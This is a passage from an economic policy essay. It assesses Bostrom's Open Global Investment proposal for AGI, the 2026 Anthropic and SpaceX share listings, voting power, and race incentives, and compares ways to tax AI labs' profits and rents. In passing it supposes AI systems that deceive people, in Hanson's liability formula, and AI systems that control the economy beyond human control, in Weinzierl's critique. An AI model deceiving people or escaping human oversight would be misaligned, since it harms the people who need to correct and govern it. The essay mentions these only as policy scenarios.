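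The Gini coefficient can also exaggerate differences in power. If three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, any two of them form a majority, so all three are equally powerful. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, captures this by counting how often each voter could change the result by switching sides. By this measure, founders who vote together with 50.1% have all the power and everyone else has none. A Gini coefficient based on power instead of votes would be almost exactly 1 for the company and would stay at 0.958 for the democracy.

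A real national project might not be democratic either. If it were as secret as the Manhattan Project, a few officials would make the decisions, and its coefficient for power would also be close to 1. Bostrom's calculation is therefore reasonable evidence about who would receive the profits, but almost none about who would be in charge. Better evidence of that would be how many people must agree to a decision and who could stop it. At Anthropic, for example, the trust that elects most directors is a check on the founders, but a calculation from shareholder votes would miss it.

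### Rewarding the people who raised the risk

In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Wei Dai objected that OGI would legitimise enormous fortunes for the founders and early investors of AI companies. Dai believes these people made a catastrophe more likely by speeding up AI development. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. The company listed at about 1,500 times that valuation, although dilution made the return per share smaller. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of stock in the offering, an average of $250 million each.

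Bostrom replied that society does not usually tie people's income to their effect on the risk of catastrophe, and that it should hesitate to confiscate money people made under the existing rules. He suggested expressing disapproval through moral criticism. He also thought OGI could accommodate somewhat higher taxes on the very largest fortunes, but not rates near 100%.

His reply is stronger about past investments than future ones. OGI would assure the next founder, before they had taken any risks, that governments would protect whatever they earned. Another participant in the discussion pointed to a remedy for this, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for extra legal liability. A company whose AI caused harm would owe

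*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*,

where *H* is the harm to the victims, *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers would set, and *N* counts how many of eight warning signs were present. The signs include an AI that improves itself or deceives people. With $2 billion of harm, *M* at $1 billion, *F* at 2 and three warning signs, the company would owe $24 billion. Hanson's rule would penalise risky behaviour without confiscating anyone's past gains, so it seems compatible with OGI. However, it could not collect from a company that had gone bankrupt, or after a disaster that left no courts to sue in.

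### People without money to invest

Bostrom admits that OGI gives people in poor countries very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under a national project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on these people's behalf and let them decide how to vote.

But the market price of a share already includes the profits that investors expect, so a buyer gains only if AI proves more profitable than they expect. A poor country that spends $100 million on AI shares has $100 million less for hospitals. The shares may still be sensible insurance, because they would probably rise in value if AI replaced the country's workers. But a country that could not afford them would receive nothing.

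Bostrom also considers, but does not rely on, the argument that AI might create so much wealth that its distribution would hardly matter. If one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of the stars in them, each person alive today could have about ten solar systems. But such wealth may never exist, rich people may become less generous, and some of what people want, such as status, depends on having more than others. A promise of distant abundance would also do little to calm a government that feared losing the race to AGI.

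### Whether a government can bind itself

Another reader argued that no foreign government would trust an American guarantee after Donald Trump's conduct in office. Bostrom called this an overstatement, since foreign investors were still buying American assets and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds was not especially high by historical standards. He added that if people had lost faith in America's diplomatic promises but still trusted its property law, that would support his case for relying on property law.

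Bond markets are weak evidence here because they mainly reflect whether investors expect the government to repay its debts and control inflation, and it could do both while taking over an AI company. Anthropic's dispute with the government in 2026 is more relevant. The order to suspend two models supports the sceptics, while the court ruling against the Pentagon supports Bostrom's trust in the courts. Neither event shows what would happen if a single company had a decisive military technology.

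A third critic noted that OGI would work badly in China, where property rights are weaker and the ruling party has more influence over companies. Bostrom answered that a Chinese company would count as an example of OGI only if foreign investors could rely on their rights. This answer keeps the definition intact, but the model is then of little use for one of the two countries most likely to develop AGI.

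### Why rivals would keep racing

Owning shares in an American lab gives China some of the profits if the lab succeeds, but not the technology. The United States might also refuse to export the most capable systems. Bostrom accepts that rivals would therefore continue their own projects, but he thinks owning shares might make them race a little less hard.

A simple example suggests how much owning shares in an American AI company would reduce a rival country's incentive to race. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the country, of which 40 is profit and 60 is security. Racing costs 10 and gives it a 30% chance of winning, so racing is worth 30 − 10 = 20. Now suppose the country owns 20% of the American company, which would also make a profit of 40 if it won. The country's shares are worth 8 if the Americans win and nothing if they lose. Racing therefore creates a 30% chance that the shares become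 worthless, an average loss of 2.4. The country still races, because racing is still worth 17.6 to it.

The shares would change the country's decision only if the cost of racing were between 27.6 and 30. Bostrom imagines such a case, in which everyone can see that the race is extremely likely to end in disaster and a small extra incentive is enough to make a country stop.

Shares could still make the race safer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams that could each move faster by neglecting safety. Teams were more careful when they minded less if a rival won. Owning shares in the rival should have a similar effect, though it would be small for a country that gained 8 units of profit but lost 60 units of security.

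Relations between the United States and China may also deteriorate for reasons unrelated to share ownership. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic has warned investors that the United States could restrict AI companies' dealings with Chinese entities and that China could retaliate. The company also warned that strict rules in Western countries could help competitors elsewhere.

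### Would investors defend the company against regulation too?

Bostrom expects influential shareholders to oppose any attempt to seize the company, because they would lose money. Some evidence supports this. Ahmed Tahoun and Laurence van Lent found that members of Congress with more personal wealth in financial companies were more likely to vote for the 2008 bank bailout. Small stakes may affect ordinary voters too. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis Israeli or Palestinian financial assets to trade. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), they reported that the recipients became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

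But shareholders also lose money from safety rules. Suppose a rule would cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 10%, or $150 billion, and prevent $300 billion of expected harm to the American public. An official with $1 million of the company's shares would lose $100,000, while the average American would gain about $900. The rule is worthwhile, yet its opponents have far more reason to organise than its beneficiaries do. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

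If the officials who should block a dangerous plan own shares in the company, the government is less independent of the company than it seems. This weakens Bostrom's argument that each could block such a plan. Rules requiring officials to sell their shares would help, but would also remove some of the defenders that OGI is meant to create.

Investors who spread their money widely have different interests. Suppose the same rule spares all other companies a 1% loss. A fund with 5% of its money in AI labs loses 0.5% of its total value on them but avoids losing 0.95% on everything else, so it should support the rule. The fund benefits as long as labs make up less than about 9% of its investments. A founder with nearly everything in one lab would lose almost 10%.

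Under OGI, millions of people with small stakes held through broad funds would be less likely to block regulation than powerful people with large stakes. However, small investors would also have little reason to resist if a government tried to seize the lab. Investors with large stakes would defend the lab more effectively, but they would also fight harder against costly safety rules.

Britain's privatisations show that even millions of shareholders may not prevent a special tax. Margaret Thatcher's government sold companies such as British Telecom and British Gas to the public, and the number of individual shareholders rose from about 3 million to about 11 million during the 1980s. But the proportion of the British stock market that individuals owned fell from about 28% to about 20%, because many buyers quickly sold their small holdings. No later government renationalised those two companies,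 but in 1997 a new Labour government imposed a one-off tax of £5.2 billion on the privatised utilities.

### Scoring the 2026 listings

When Bostrom wrote, Alphabet and Meta were listed but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private. He expected disclosure rules, lawsuits and the risk of losing control to discourage the private companies from listing. To reassure their founders, he suggested unequal share classes and public benefit corporations, both of which Anthropic has since used.

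| Feature | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Wide international shareholding | Partly: open to foreign buyers, but the public bought only about 6% | Partly: open to foreign buyers, but Musk has the largest stake |
| Protection against expropriation | Weak: ordinary property law | Weak: ordinary property law |
| Strengthened governance | Partly: an independent trust elects most directors | No: Musk chooses most directors and limits shareholder suits |
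| Government rules for responsible AI | Partly: California's disclosure law and occasional federal orders | Partly: the same |
| International agreements | Hardly any | Hardly any |

Anthropic comes closer to OGI than SpaceX does, mainly because of its trust. It falls furthest short on protection from government interference. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning that its views on AI safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which describes an earlier version of the prospectus, also lists lost revenue and disruption as risks. Bostrom's model calls for leaders to reassure investors regularly, but Anthropic was warning investors about its own government.

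### Which foreign investors could buy

A foreign investor's access to a lab's shares depends on whether they can take part in the offering or must buy on the exchange afterwards, what their own country allows, and whether American authorities will review the purchase.

Anthropic's offering was unusually open to individual investors. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, reports that individuals in Europe, Australia and Japan could take part, and Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* describes a separate arrangement for British investors. Dina also cites a Bloomberg report that the company might reserve up to a fifth of the offering for individuals. At the offering's final size, a fifth would have been about $19 billion of stock, or 1.2% of the fully diluted company, for individuals in all countries combined.

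Other foreign investors could buy once trading began. On its first day, Anthropic was the most-traded stock on Singapore's online brokerages, according to *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026). State funds had invested earlier. Singapore's GIC helped lead a funding round in February 2026, and Qatar's investment authority took part in one in 2025.

Savers in China, America's main rival, have much less access. China lets each citizen convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and not for buying foreign shares directly. Chinese savers generally have to invest abroad through approved funds with limited quotas. American sanctions exclude some investors in other countries, such as Russia and Iran. A stock market listing therefore opens ownership of a lab mainly to people in countries already on good terms with the United States.

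In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, screens foreign purchases for threats to national security. It normally does not review small purchases on the stock exchange, even of shares in sensitive companies. It can review a purchase that gives a foreign buyer control. In companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, it can also review a small stake that comes with a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. It may then block the purchase, cap the buyer's stake or limit its votes.

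Purely passive purchases of up to 10% of a company's votes are generally exempt from review. To hold 10% of the general vote at Anthropic, an investor would need about 20% of the Class A shares, worth about $158 billion. Almost any foreign saver or fund could therefore buy Class A shares without a review, as long as it did not seek influence. The nonvoting Class N shares fit these rules even better, and a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought some of them.

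The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025) makes a similar distinction, welcoming passive investment from all countries but promising tighter limits on Chinese investment in sensitive technologies, including AI. Bostrom hoped that rival countries would feel less need to race if they shared in both the profits and the control of an American lab, but American policy offers them some of the profits only if they do not seek control.

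## Taxing the returns

A tax can give people who own no shares part of a lab's profits, whether or not the lab agrees. The United States already taxes companies and their shareholders, so its tax revenue from AI should rise with the labs' profits. How much it rises depends on what the labs can deduct and on who owns their shares.

### Following one dollar of profit

The federal corporate income tax rate is 21%. A lab that makes $1 of taxable profit pays 21 cents and keeps 79. If it pays the 79 cents as a dividend to a wealthy American, she owes 23.8% of it, or 18.8 cents. If the lab keeps the money, its shares should be worth about 79 cents more, and she owes nothing until she sells them, when she pays 23.8% of the gain.

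If a shareholder never sells, her heirs inherit the shares for tax purposes at their value on the day she died, so nobody pays income tax on the gain up to then. The estate tax is 40%, but in 2026 it applies only to the part of an estate above $15 million, and rich families use trusts to shrink that part.

| What happens to the 79 cents | Further federal tax | Total tax on the dollar |
|---|---|---|
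| Dividend to a top-rate American | 18.8¢ | 39.8¢ |
| Lab keeps it, and the same shareholder sells years later | 18.8¢ | 39.8¢ |
| Lab keeps it, and the shareholder dies with less than $15 million | None | 21¢ |
| Lab keeps it, and the estate pays 40% | 31.6¢ | 52.6¢ |
| Dividend to an American pension fund or charity | None at this stage | 21¢ |
| Dividend to a foreigner at a typical treaty rate of 15% | 11.9¢ | 32.9¢ |
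| Lab keeps it, and the shareholder gives the shares to charity | Refund of up to 27.7¢ | −6.7¢ |

The last row is negative because a donor pays no tax on the gain and can also deduct the shares' market value from other income, which saves up to 35% of that value. The deduction for donated shares usually can't exceed 30% of the donor's income in a year, or 20% for gifts to most private foundations, so a founder whose wealth is nearly all unsold stock may be unable to use much of the deduction. The exemption from capital gains tax has no such limit. Anthropic's founders would owe about $37 billion in tax if they sold the roughly $156 billion of stock they have pledged to donate, but they owe nothing if they donate it.

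Few shareholders pay the full 39.8 cents. Rosenthal and Burke found that taxable American accounts hold only about a quarter of American corporate stock. Foreigners, retirement accounts and charities hold most of the rest.

*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes several bills that would close these gaps. Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax the gain on traded shares every year, whether or not the owner sold them. For assets that are hard to value, the owner would pay at sale, with an extra charge to cancel the benefit of paying later. A stock market listing makes such a tax much easier to collect, because tax officials can look up the price of a founder's shares.

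### A lab with $200 billion of profit

Suppose a lab reports $200 billion of pre-tax profit. If all of it is taxable, the lab owes $42 billion, or about $156 for each of America's roughly 270 million adults.

A 2025 law permanently allows companies to deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose the lab buys $150 billion of computers and deducts all of it. Its accounts instead show a $50 billion charge for wear on older computers, whose cost it has already deducted for tax. Its taxable profit is therefore $100 billion lower than its reported profit.

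Stock pay lowers taxable profit by another $20 billion, because the shares have risen since the lab promised them to staff, and the tax deduction uses the later value. The lab also has $50 billion of past losses. Companies can carry losses forward indefinitely, but can use them to offset only 80% of taxable profit in any one year.

| | Full tax | Large deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported profit | $200 billion | $200 billion |
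| Computers | None | −$100 billion |
| Stock pay | None | −$20 billion |
| Past losses | None | −$50 billion |
| Taxable profit | $200 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax at 21% | $42 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Tax due after the 15% minimum | $42 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Revenue per American adult | $156 | $28 |

The minimum tax is a backstop for companies that report more than $1 billion of profit a year. It excludes the deduction for stock pay but allows those for computers and past losses, so the lab owes 15% of $50 billion, or $7.5 billion. Domestic research spending doesn't affect this comparison, because companies deduct it immediately for both tax and accounting purposes. A separate research credit could lower the bill further.

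The lab in the second column pays less than 4% of its reported profit in tax, which is realistic for a large technology company. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

Part of the difference between the columns is delayed revenue rather than lost revenue. If the lab had to deduct the cost of its $150 billion of computers over five years, it would pay $25 billion more tax in the first year and less in the next four. At a discount rate of 8%, deducting everything at once is worth only about $4.3 billion to the lab. But a lab that buys more computers every year can keep postponing the tax.

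### Taxing rent without deterring investment

A cash-flow tax can collect part of a company's economic rent (its profit beyond what investors need) without discouraging investment. The company deducts the whole cost *I* immediately, gets a refund if it has no profit to deduct it from, and pays tax on all later receipts, but cannot deduct interest. If those receipts are worth *R* today and the tax rate is *τ*, then

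*value of the investment after tax = (1 − τ)(R − I)*.

If the investment was worth making before the tax, *R* − *I* is positive, and it stays positive after the tax at any rate below 100%. A marginal investment, where *R* equals *I*, bears no tax.

A $100 data centre whose investors need an 8% return can illustrate the difference between a 50% cash-flow tax and an ordinary 50% tax on profit.

| Receipts after one year | Return before tax | Return with the profit tax | Return with the cash-flow tax |
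|---|---|---|---|
| $108 | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| $130 | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Under the cash-flow tax, the government in effect pays half the cost and takes half the receipts. Investors put in $50 and get back $54 or $65, which is the same percentage return as before on half as much money. The profit tax, by contrast, would stop them from building the first data centre.

A government can get a similar result each year with

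*tax = τ × (profit − r × capital invested)*,

where *r* is the normal return. If the lab with $200 billion of profit has invested $500 billion and *r* is 8%, its rent is $160 billion. A 50% tax would raise $80 billion, or $296 per adult.

Losses make it difficult to tax only excessive profit. Suppose ten labs each invest $100, one earns $1,000 and the other nine earn nothing. Together they only get their money back, so there is no rent. A 50% tax on the winner's $900 profit would leave the group with a $450 loss. If the government also refunded half of each loser's $100, it would pay out the same $450 and the group would break even. Windfall taxes usually take money from the winners without compensating the losers, so they can deter risky investment even when they seem to take only excessive profit.

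American law is already partway to a cash-flow tax, because it lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately. But companies can also deduct much of their interest, and the two deductions together can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy.

Wamhoff and colleagues object that immediate deduction favours machines over people. A company that spends $500,000 on a machine can deduct all of it in the first year, while one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years must spread the deduction over those years. At a discount rate of 8%, the machine's advantage is about $29,000. But the comparison assumes that the company borrows to buy the machine. If it paid cash, it would deduct each expense when it paid it. The bias in this example therefore comes mostly from the loan, and limits on interest deductions would address it more directly. Payroll taxes, which employers owe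 on wages but not on machines, favour machines whether or not the company borrows.

### Comparing the taxes

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares taxes on AI by who bears them, how much activity escapes them and how much they reduce innovation. Whoever sends a tax to the government may not be the one who bears it. If several labs compete closely, they have little profit to absorb a tax on sales, so their customers pay most of it.

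| Tax | Who mainly bears it | How people avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher corporate tax | Shareholders, and workers to a lesser extent | Large deductions, moving profits abroad | Discourages it, but less with immediate deductions |
| Tax on economic rent | Owners of unusually profitable companies | Inflating costs, moving patents and models abroad | Little, if losses earn a refund |
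| Yearly tax on wealth or unsold gains | Wealthy owners | Undervaluing private assets, emigrating | Reduces the reward for saving |
| Consumption tax | Everyone who spends | Buying abroad, unrecorded sales | Little |
| Tax on chips or computing | Labs at first, then customers | Building data centres abroad | Discourages it directly |
| Tax on AI output | Mostly customers | Running free models privately | Discourages business use, unless businesses are exempt |

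A consumption tax takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, because poor households spend most of what they earn. A government can reverse this by dividing the revenue equally among households. With a 20% tax, a household that spends $30,000 pays $6,000, and one that spends $120,000 pays $24,000. If each gets back $15,000, the first gains $9,000 and the second loses $9,000.

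A tax on AI that businesses use can lead them to choose a more expensive way to do the same work. Suppose AI can do a job for $95 that a person does for $100. A 10% tax raises the price of the AI to $104.50, so the company hires the person. The tax raises no revenue, and the job costs $5 more than it had to. Supporters may answer that the tax was meant to keep the person employed. In that case, they should judge it by the jobs it saves and not count on it for revenue.

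### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, asks how governments should raise money if machines do nearly all valuable work. It considers two stages. In the first, labour earns little, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes that benefit no human consumer.

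Taxes on work would fail first. If *s* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise, the most a tax on wages can raise, as a fraction of output, is

*s* / (1 + *εs*).

The table assumes that *ε* is 0.5.

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a fraction of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
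| 10% | 95% | 10% |

American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of output. If labour's share of output fell below about 29%, even the harshest wage tax could not raise that much.

Korinek and Lockwood's main answer for the first stage is a consumption tax. A permanent consumption tax at rate *τ* has the same effect as a tax of *τ*/(1 + *τ*) on wages and on the wealth people already own. With a 25% tax, someone with $1,000 of savings can buy $800 of goods today. If she invests the money at 8% for a year, she can buy $864. The tax leaves her return at 8%, whereas a 50% tax on investment income would cut it to 4%. They calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all current American taxes.

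They would tax tokens only when a household buys the AI service, and would exempt businesses. They oppose taxing robots or computing at this stage, except as a second choice if consumption taxes prove too hard to collect. A tax on labour-replacing machines can be useful earlier, because it steers inventors towards tools that make workers more productive. But such a tax protects little once labour has lost most of its value.

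In the second stage consumption taxes fail too, because the AI systems or their few owners reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree: a large harvest now means a smaller tree later. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on AI capital is

1 − *β*,

where *β* is how much people value consumption next year compared with this year. If *β* is 0.96, the rate is 4%. On a company worth $1.5 trillion, that would raise $60 billion a year. The answer depends heavily on the model, however. With a different but common assumption about how people trade present for future consumption, and capital growing at 20% a year, the best rate rises to about 11%.

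*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a plainer summary of the argument, discloses that Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic. Its advice against taxing computing would suit the labs, but that advice follows from a standard result in tax theory that predates the labs by decades. Korinek and Lockwood also support taxing monopoly profits heavily, which would not be in the labs' interest.

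### Objections to their plan

A consumption tax collects little from a fortune whose owner spends little of it. Each of Anthropic's founders owns roughly $20 billion of stock. If one of them spent $20 million a year, a 25% consumption tax would collect $5 million a year, or 0.025% of that wealth. In theory, the rest of the tax comes due when the founder or an heir spends the money. Until then, the founder can use the whole fortune to buy companies or influence.

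In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) argues that the two worry too much about taxing capital. Most governments already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits, and he thinks they do so partly because it helps citizens see the economic system as legitimate. He expects that reason to grow stronger if a few owners of AI become extremely rich. If AI made everyone much better off, he adds, it would also matter little that these taxes somewhat slowed growth. He would spend part of the revenue on encouraging people to work, including at tasks that are unpaid today but give them a sense of purpose, instead of relying on a universal basic income.

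His sharpest question is why, in the second stage, AI systems would pay a tax if they controlled the economy and humans did not control them. A tax needs an authority that can enforce it. Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting formula therefore works only if humans keep political control after losing economic control, and it does not show how they would do so.

Other critics think the scenarios are too speculative to guide policy now. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, opposes special taxes on AI but shares the preference for consumption taxes, which he thinks make sense however AI develops. He would also reform unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of worker training. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing could slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness. Neither objection applies to a well-designed rent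 tax, which does not burden marginal investments.

### The American proposals of 2026

Members of Congress proposed several new taxes in the months before the November elections. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers have rushed to choose a tax before deciding what it should achieve. Most proposals combine at least two aims, such as helping displaced workers and making data centres pay for the strain they put on the electricity grid.

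| Proposal | Tax | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Rep. Greg Casar) | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Jobs in construction and care |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Rep. Andrea Salinas) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, housing, infrastructure |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Sen. Mark Kelly) | A charge on "computational processing" | Trust fund for workers |
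| Sen. Ron Wyden's plan | A new excise tax and smaller tax breaks for new data centres | Affected communities and workers |
| Sen. Elizabeth Warren's plan | A fee on large data centres' electricity | Workers |

Senator Bernie Sanders also proposed a one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay in their own shares.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that Casar's rates would start at 2% and 3% while unemployment is 5% or lower, and rise with unemployment. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3% of revenue is about $2 billion a year, which the company would owe even when it made a loss. That is the main attraction of taxing revenue. The main drawback is that the burden depends on the profit margin. A tax of *t* on revenue takes the same amount as a tax of

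*t* / *profit margin*

on profit. At 3%, this is 20% of profit for a lab with a 15% margin and only 4% for a monopolist with a 79% margin. A lab with a 1% margin would owe three times its profit, so it would have to raise its prices or close.

Casar chose the higher of two measures so that labs could not avoid the tax by redefining a token. Each lab defines its own tokens, and Wamhoff and colleagues point out that the same prompt can produce different counts at different labs. If a company used a model that anyone can download to cut workforce costs, that company would pay the tax, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar. Tax officials would then have to decide why the company hired fewer people, which is harder than reading a lab's sales figures.

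Kelly's bill also has a problem in how it defines what it taxes. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, notes that the bill counts each 10 kilobytes of data as one unit of processing. A one-megabyte picture would therefore count as about 100 units and a 1,700-word legal memo as about one, although writing the memo might take far more computing.

Salinas's tax is the easiest to measure, because most data centres have an electricity meter. It would apply to those with more than one megawatt of capacity, and Thomson Reuters reports that she estimates it would raise $1.76 billion a year, or less than $7 per American adult. The estimate implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is what Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated all American data centres used in 2023, so the tax would probably raise more now. It would barely slow AI development, because an AI chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts all year,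 including its cooling, would cost its owner about $130 in tax, compared with tens of thousands of dollars to buy.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Casar introduced his bill on 6 August, and it went to committee. Bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a tax bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

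### Which countries can tax a lab

The United States can tax an American lab's profits. Countries where the lab has customers can tax its sales there, and countries where its shareholders live can tax their dividends and capital gains.

Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. A lab can serve millions of people over the internet without one. Suppose the lab with $200 billion of profit has $500 billion of revenue, and 5% of that revenue, or $25 billion, comes from a country whose residents own 0.1% of the shares. Households account for $10 billion of those sales, and the lab's small sales office in the country earns $25 million. Suppose also that the lab pays out all its profit after American tax.

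| Tax | Calculation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax on the sales office | 25% × $25 million | $6 million |
| Tax on residents' dividends | 20% × $158 million | $32 million |
| Digital services tax | 3% × $25 billion | $750 million |
| Value-added tax on households | 20% × $10 billion | $2 billion |

The value-added tax raises the most, but the country's own residents pay it. It shares the cost of public services among the lab's users without taking much from the lab's owners. A digital services tax, which applies to a company's local revenue wherever it books its profit, can take more from the owners. But companies can pass this tax on too, as Google did by adding a surcharge for British advertisers after Britain introduced the tax.

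Britain has charged a 2% digital services tax since 2020, and France, Italy and Spain have charged 3%. Most of these taxes cover advertising, online marketplaces, search engines and social media, so an AI subscription may fall outside them. The United States regards them as discrimination against its companies. Canada cancelled its 3% tax in June 2025, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Countries tried to agree on a replacement through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Under this plan, the countries where a very large company has its customers would have shared the right to tax a quarter of its profit above 10% of revenue. In the example, the lab has $150 billion of such profit, so the countries would share the right to tax $37.5 billion. The country with 5% of sales could tax $1.9 billion and collect about $470 million. The plan never took effect, largely because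 it needed American support.

The OECD's global minimum tax went further, and dozens of countries have adopted it. If a company pays less than 15% on its profits in one country, another can collect the difference. But in January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the rules that let other countries do this, because the United States has minimum taxes of its own. A country can still charge 15% on profits that an American lab books there, but a country where the lab has only users would collect almost nothing, because the lab books almost no profit in it.

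The United States taxes profits from serving foreign customers at only about 14%, to encourage companies to keep their patents and software in the country. If half the lab's profit came from foreign customers, its full-tax bill would fall from $42 billion to $35 billion.

The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a higher minimum rate for the most profitable companies, built on the OECD's rules. The higher rate would reduce the benefit of moving profits to tax havens, but it would help countries with many users only if they also received part of the revenue. The United States looks unlikely to agree after the January exemption. Governments that want their own tax still struggle to define what it would apply to, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

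### Can a government tax AI heavily and reassure investors?

Bostrom wants the American government to promise not to impose confiscatory or special punitive taxes on AI companies, but he also counts on taxes to spread the gains. These positions are compatible if the promise rules out only taxes that single out AI companies or take nearly everything.

The timing of a tax increase matters as much as its size. Suppose Congress raised the corporate tax on all companies from 21% to 35%. The lab's profit after tax would fall from $158 billion to $130 billion, or 18%. If investors had expected the old rate to last, a share they bought for $83 would lose about $15. If Congress had passed the higher rate before the listing, investors would have paid about $68 for the share and lost nothing from the tax. A surprise tax on existing wealth raises money without discouraging investment already made, but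 Korinek and Lockwood note that it looks like expropriation, and future investors would expect another such tax.

Norway shows that investors can accept a very high special tax, since foreign companies still drill there. It taxes oil companies' profits at a marginal rate of 78%, but lets them deduct investment immediately and refunds the tax value of their losses. Britain's tax on North Sea oil profits has also reached 78%, but the government has changed it several times since 2022, and companies complain about the instability. British fields are older, so the comparison can't prove that instability drove investment away. An AI lab could respond to a high tax by training its next model in another country, which oil companies can't do because they have to drill where the oil is.

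If several labs compete and earn thin profits, the promise costs the public little. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, even a 100% tax on the four labs' combined profit of $400 billion would raise less than $100 for each adult in the world. Most of AI's gains would go to others outside the labs, and governments could tax those gains through general taxes on consumption or on all companies' profits without breaking any promise to AI investors.

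The conflict is serious if one company earns enormous rents. A lab with $5 trillion of profit would owe about $1 trillion at the 21% corporate tax rate, or $3,900 per American adult, unless it could deduct most of that profit. Congress might want much more, and could pass a 60% tax on the economic rent of every company. One company would pay nearly all of it, so investors would reasonably say that the tax singled out that company. Congress could avoid this dispute by passing the tax before anyone knows which company will pay, with refunds for losses and a published maximum rate. But a later Congress could still raise the rate.

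High American taxes would also undo part of what Bostrom wants from foreign ownership. If foreigners own 40% of a lab, they receive 32% of its pre-tax profit when the American tax rate is 21%, but only 16% when it is 60%. The American government receives the difference. A tax large enough to share the gains widely among Americans therefore makes open investment more like a national project, unless the government spends some of the money abroad.

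### Taxing wealth and limiting power

Ramzanali lists checking power as one purpose of an AI tax. A corporate tax leaves a company less money for acquisitions, lobbying and computing, but it doesn't change who holds the votes, so a founder with 50.1% of them keeps majority control.

A wealth tax could reduce a founder's control if the founder had to sell shares to pay it, but this would be slow where some shares carry more votes than others. Elon Musk can sell about 70% of his SpaceX shares before he loses his voting majority. If he paid a 2% yearly wealth tax entirely by selling shares, he would keep that majority for about 60 years, or about 23 years at 5%. At Anthropic, the tax would never end the founders' majority, because they would still have the Class F share after selling their other stock.

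A large enough tax on computing could limit what a controller can build, but it would also make AI more expensive for everyone else. The tax would have to be far higher than Salinas's one cent per kilowatt-hour to affect a lab that spends billions of dollars on chips.

Heavy reliance on AI taxes might make a government less willing to restrain a lab. Federal revenue is a little over $5 trillion a year. The $42 billion in the first example is less than 1% of that, but the $1 trillion from a lab with $5 trillion of profit would be about a fifth. If officials halted that lab's most profitable model, they would also have to decide whether to cut pensions or borrow more to make up for the lost tax revenue.

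## Giving the public a stake through the state

Labs that make no profit pay no corporate income tax, yet their owners have become much richer on paper. A government that held shares in these labs would have gained too. Unlike taxes, shares can also carry voting rights.

### Four ways to acquire shares

Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $100 each, and a government wants about a tenth of it. The government can buy ten shares from their owners for $1,000. Taxpayers provide the money, and the remaining shareholders neither gain nor lose. It can give the company $1,000 of support in return for ten new shares, which gives the government 10 of 110 shares, or 9.1%. It can also levy shares as a tax by making the company issue 11 new ones and hand them over. The company is still worth $10,000, so each share falls to about $90 and the existing owners lose about $1,000 in total. The government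 can instead nationalise the whole company, which costs $10,000 at the market price.

| Method | Who pays | Who votes the shares | Who receives the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying shares | Taxpayers, or a fund's earlier savings | The fund's managers | The treasury, or citizens if the law provides for payments |
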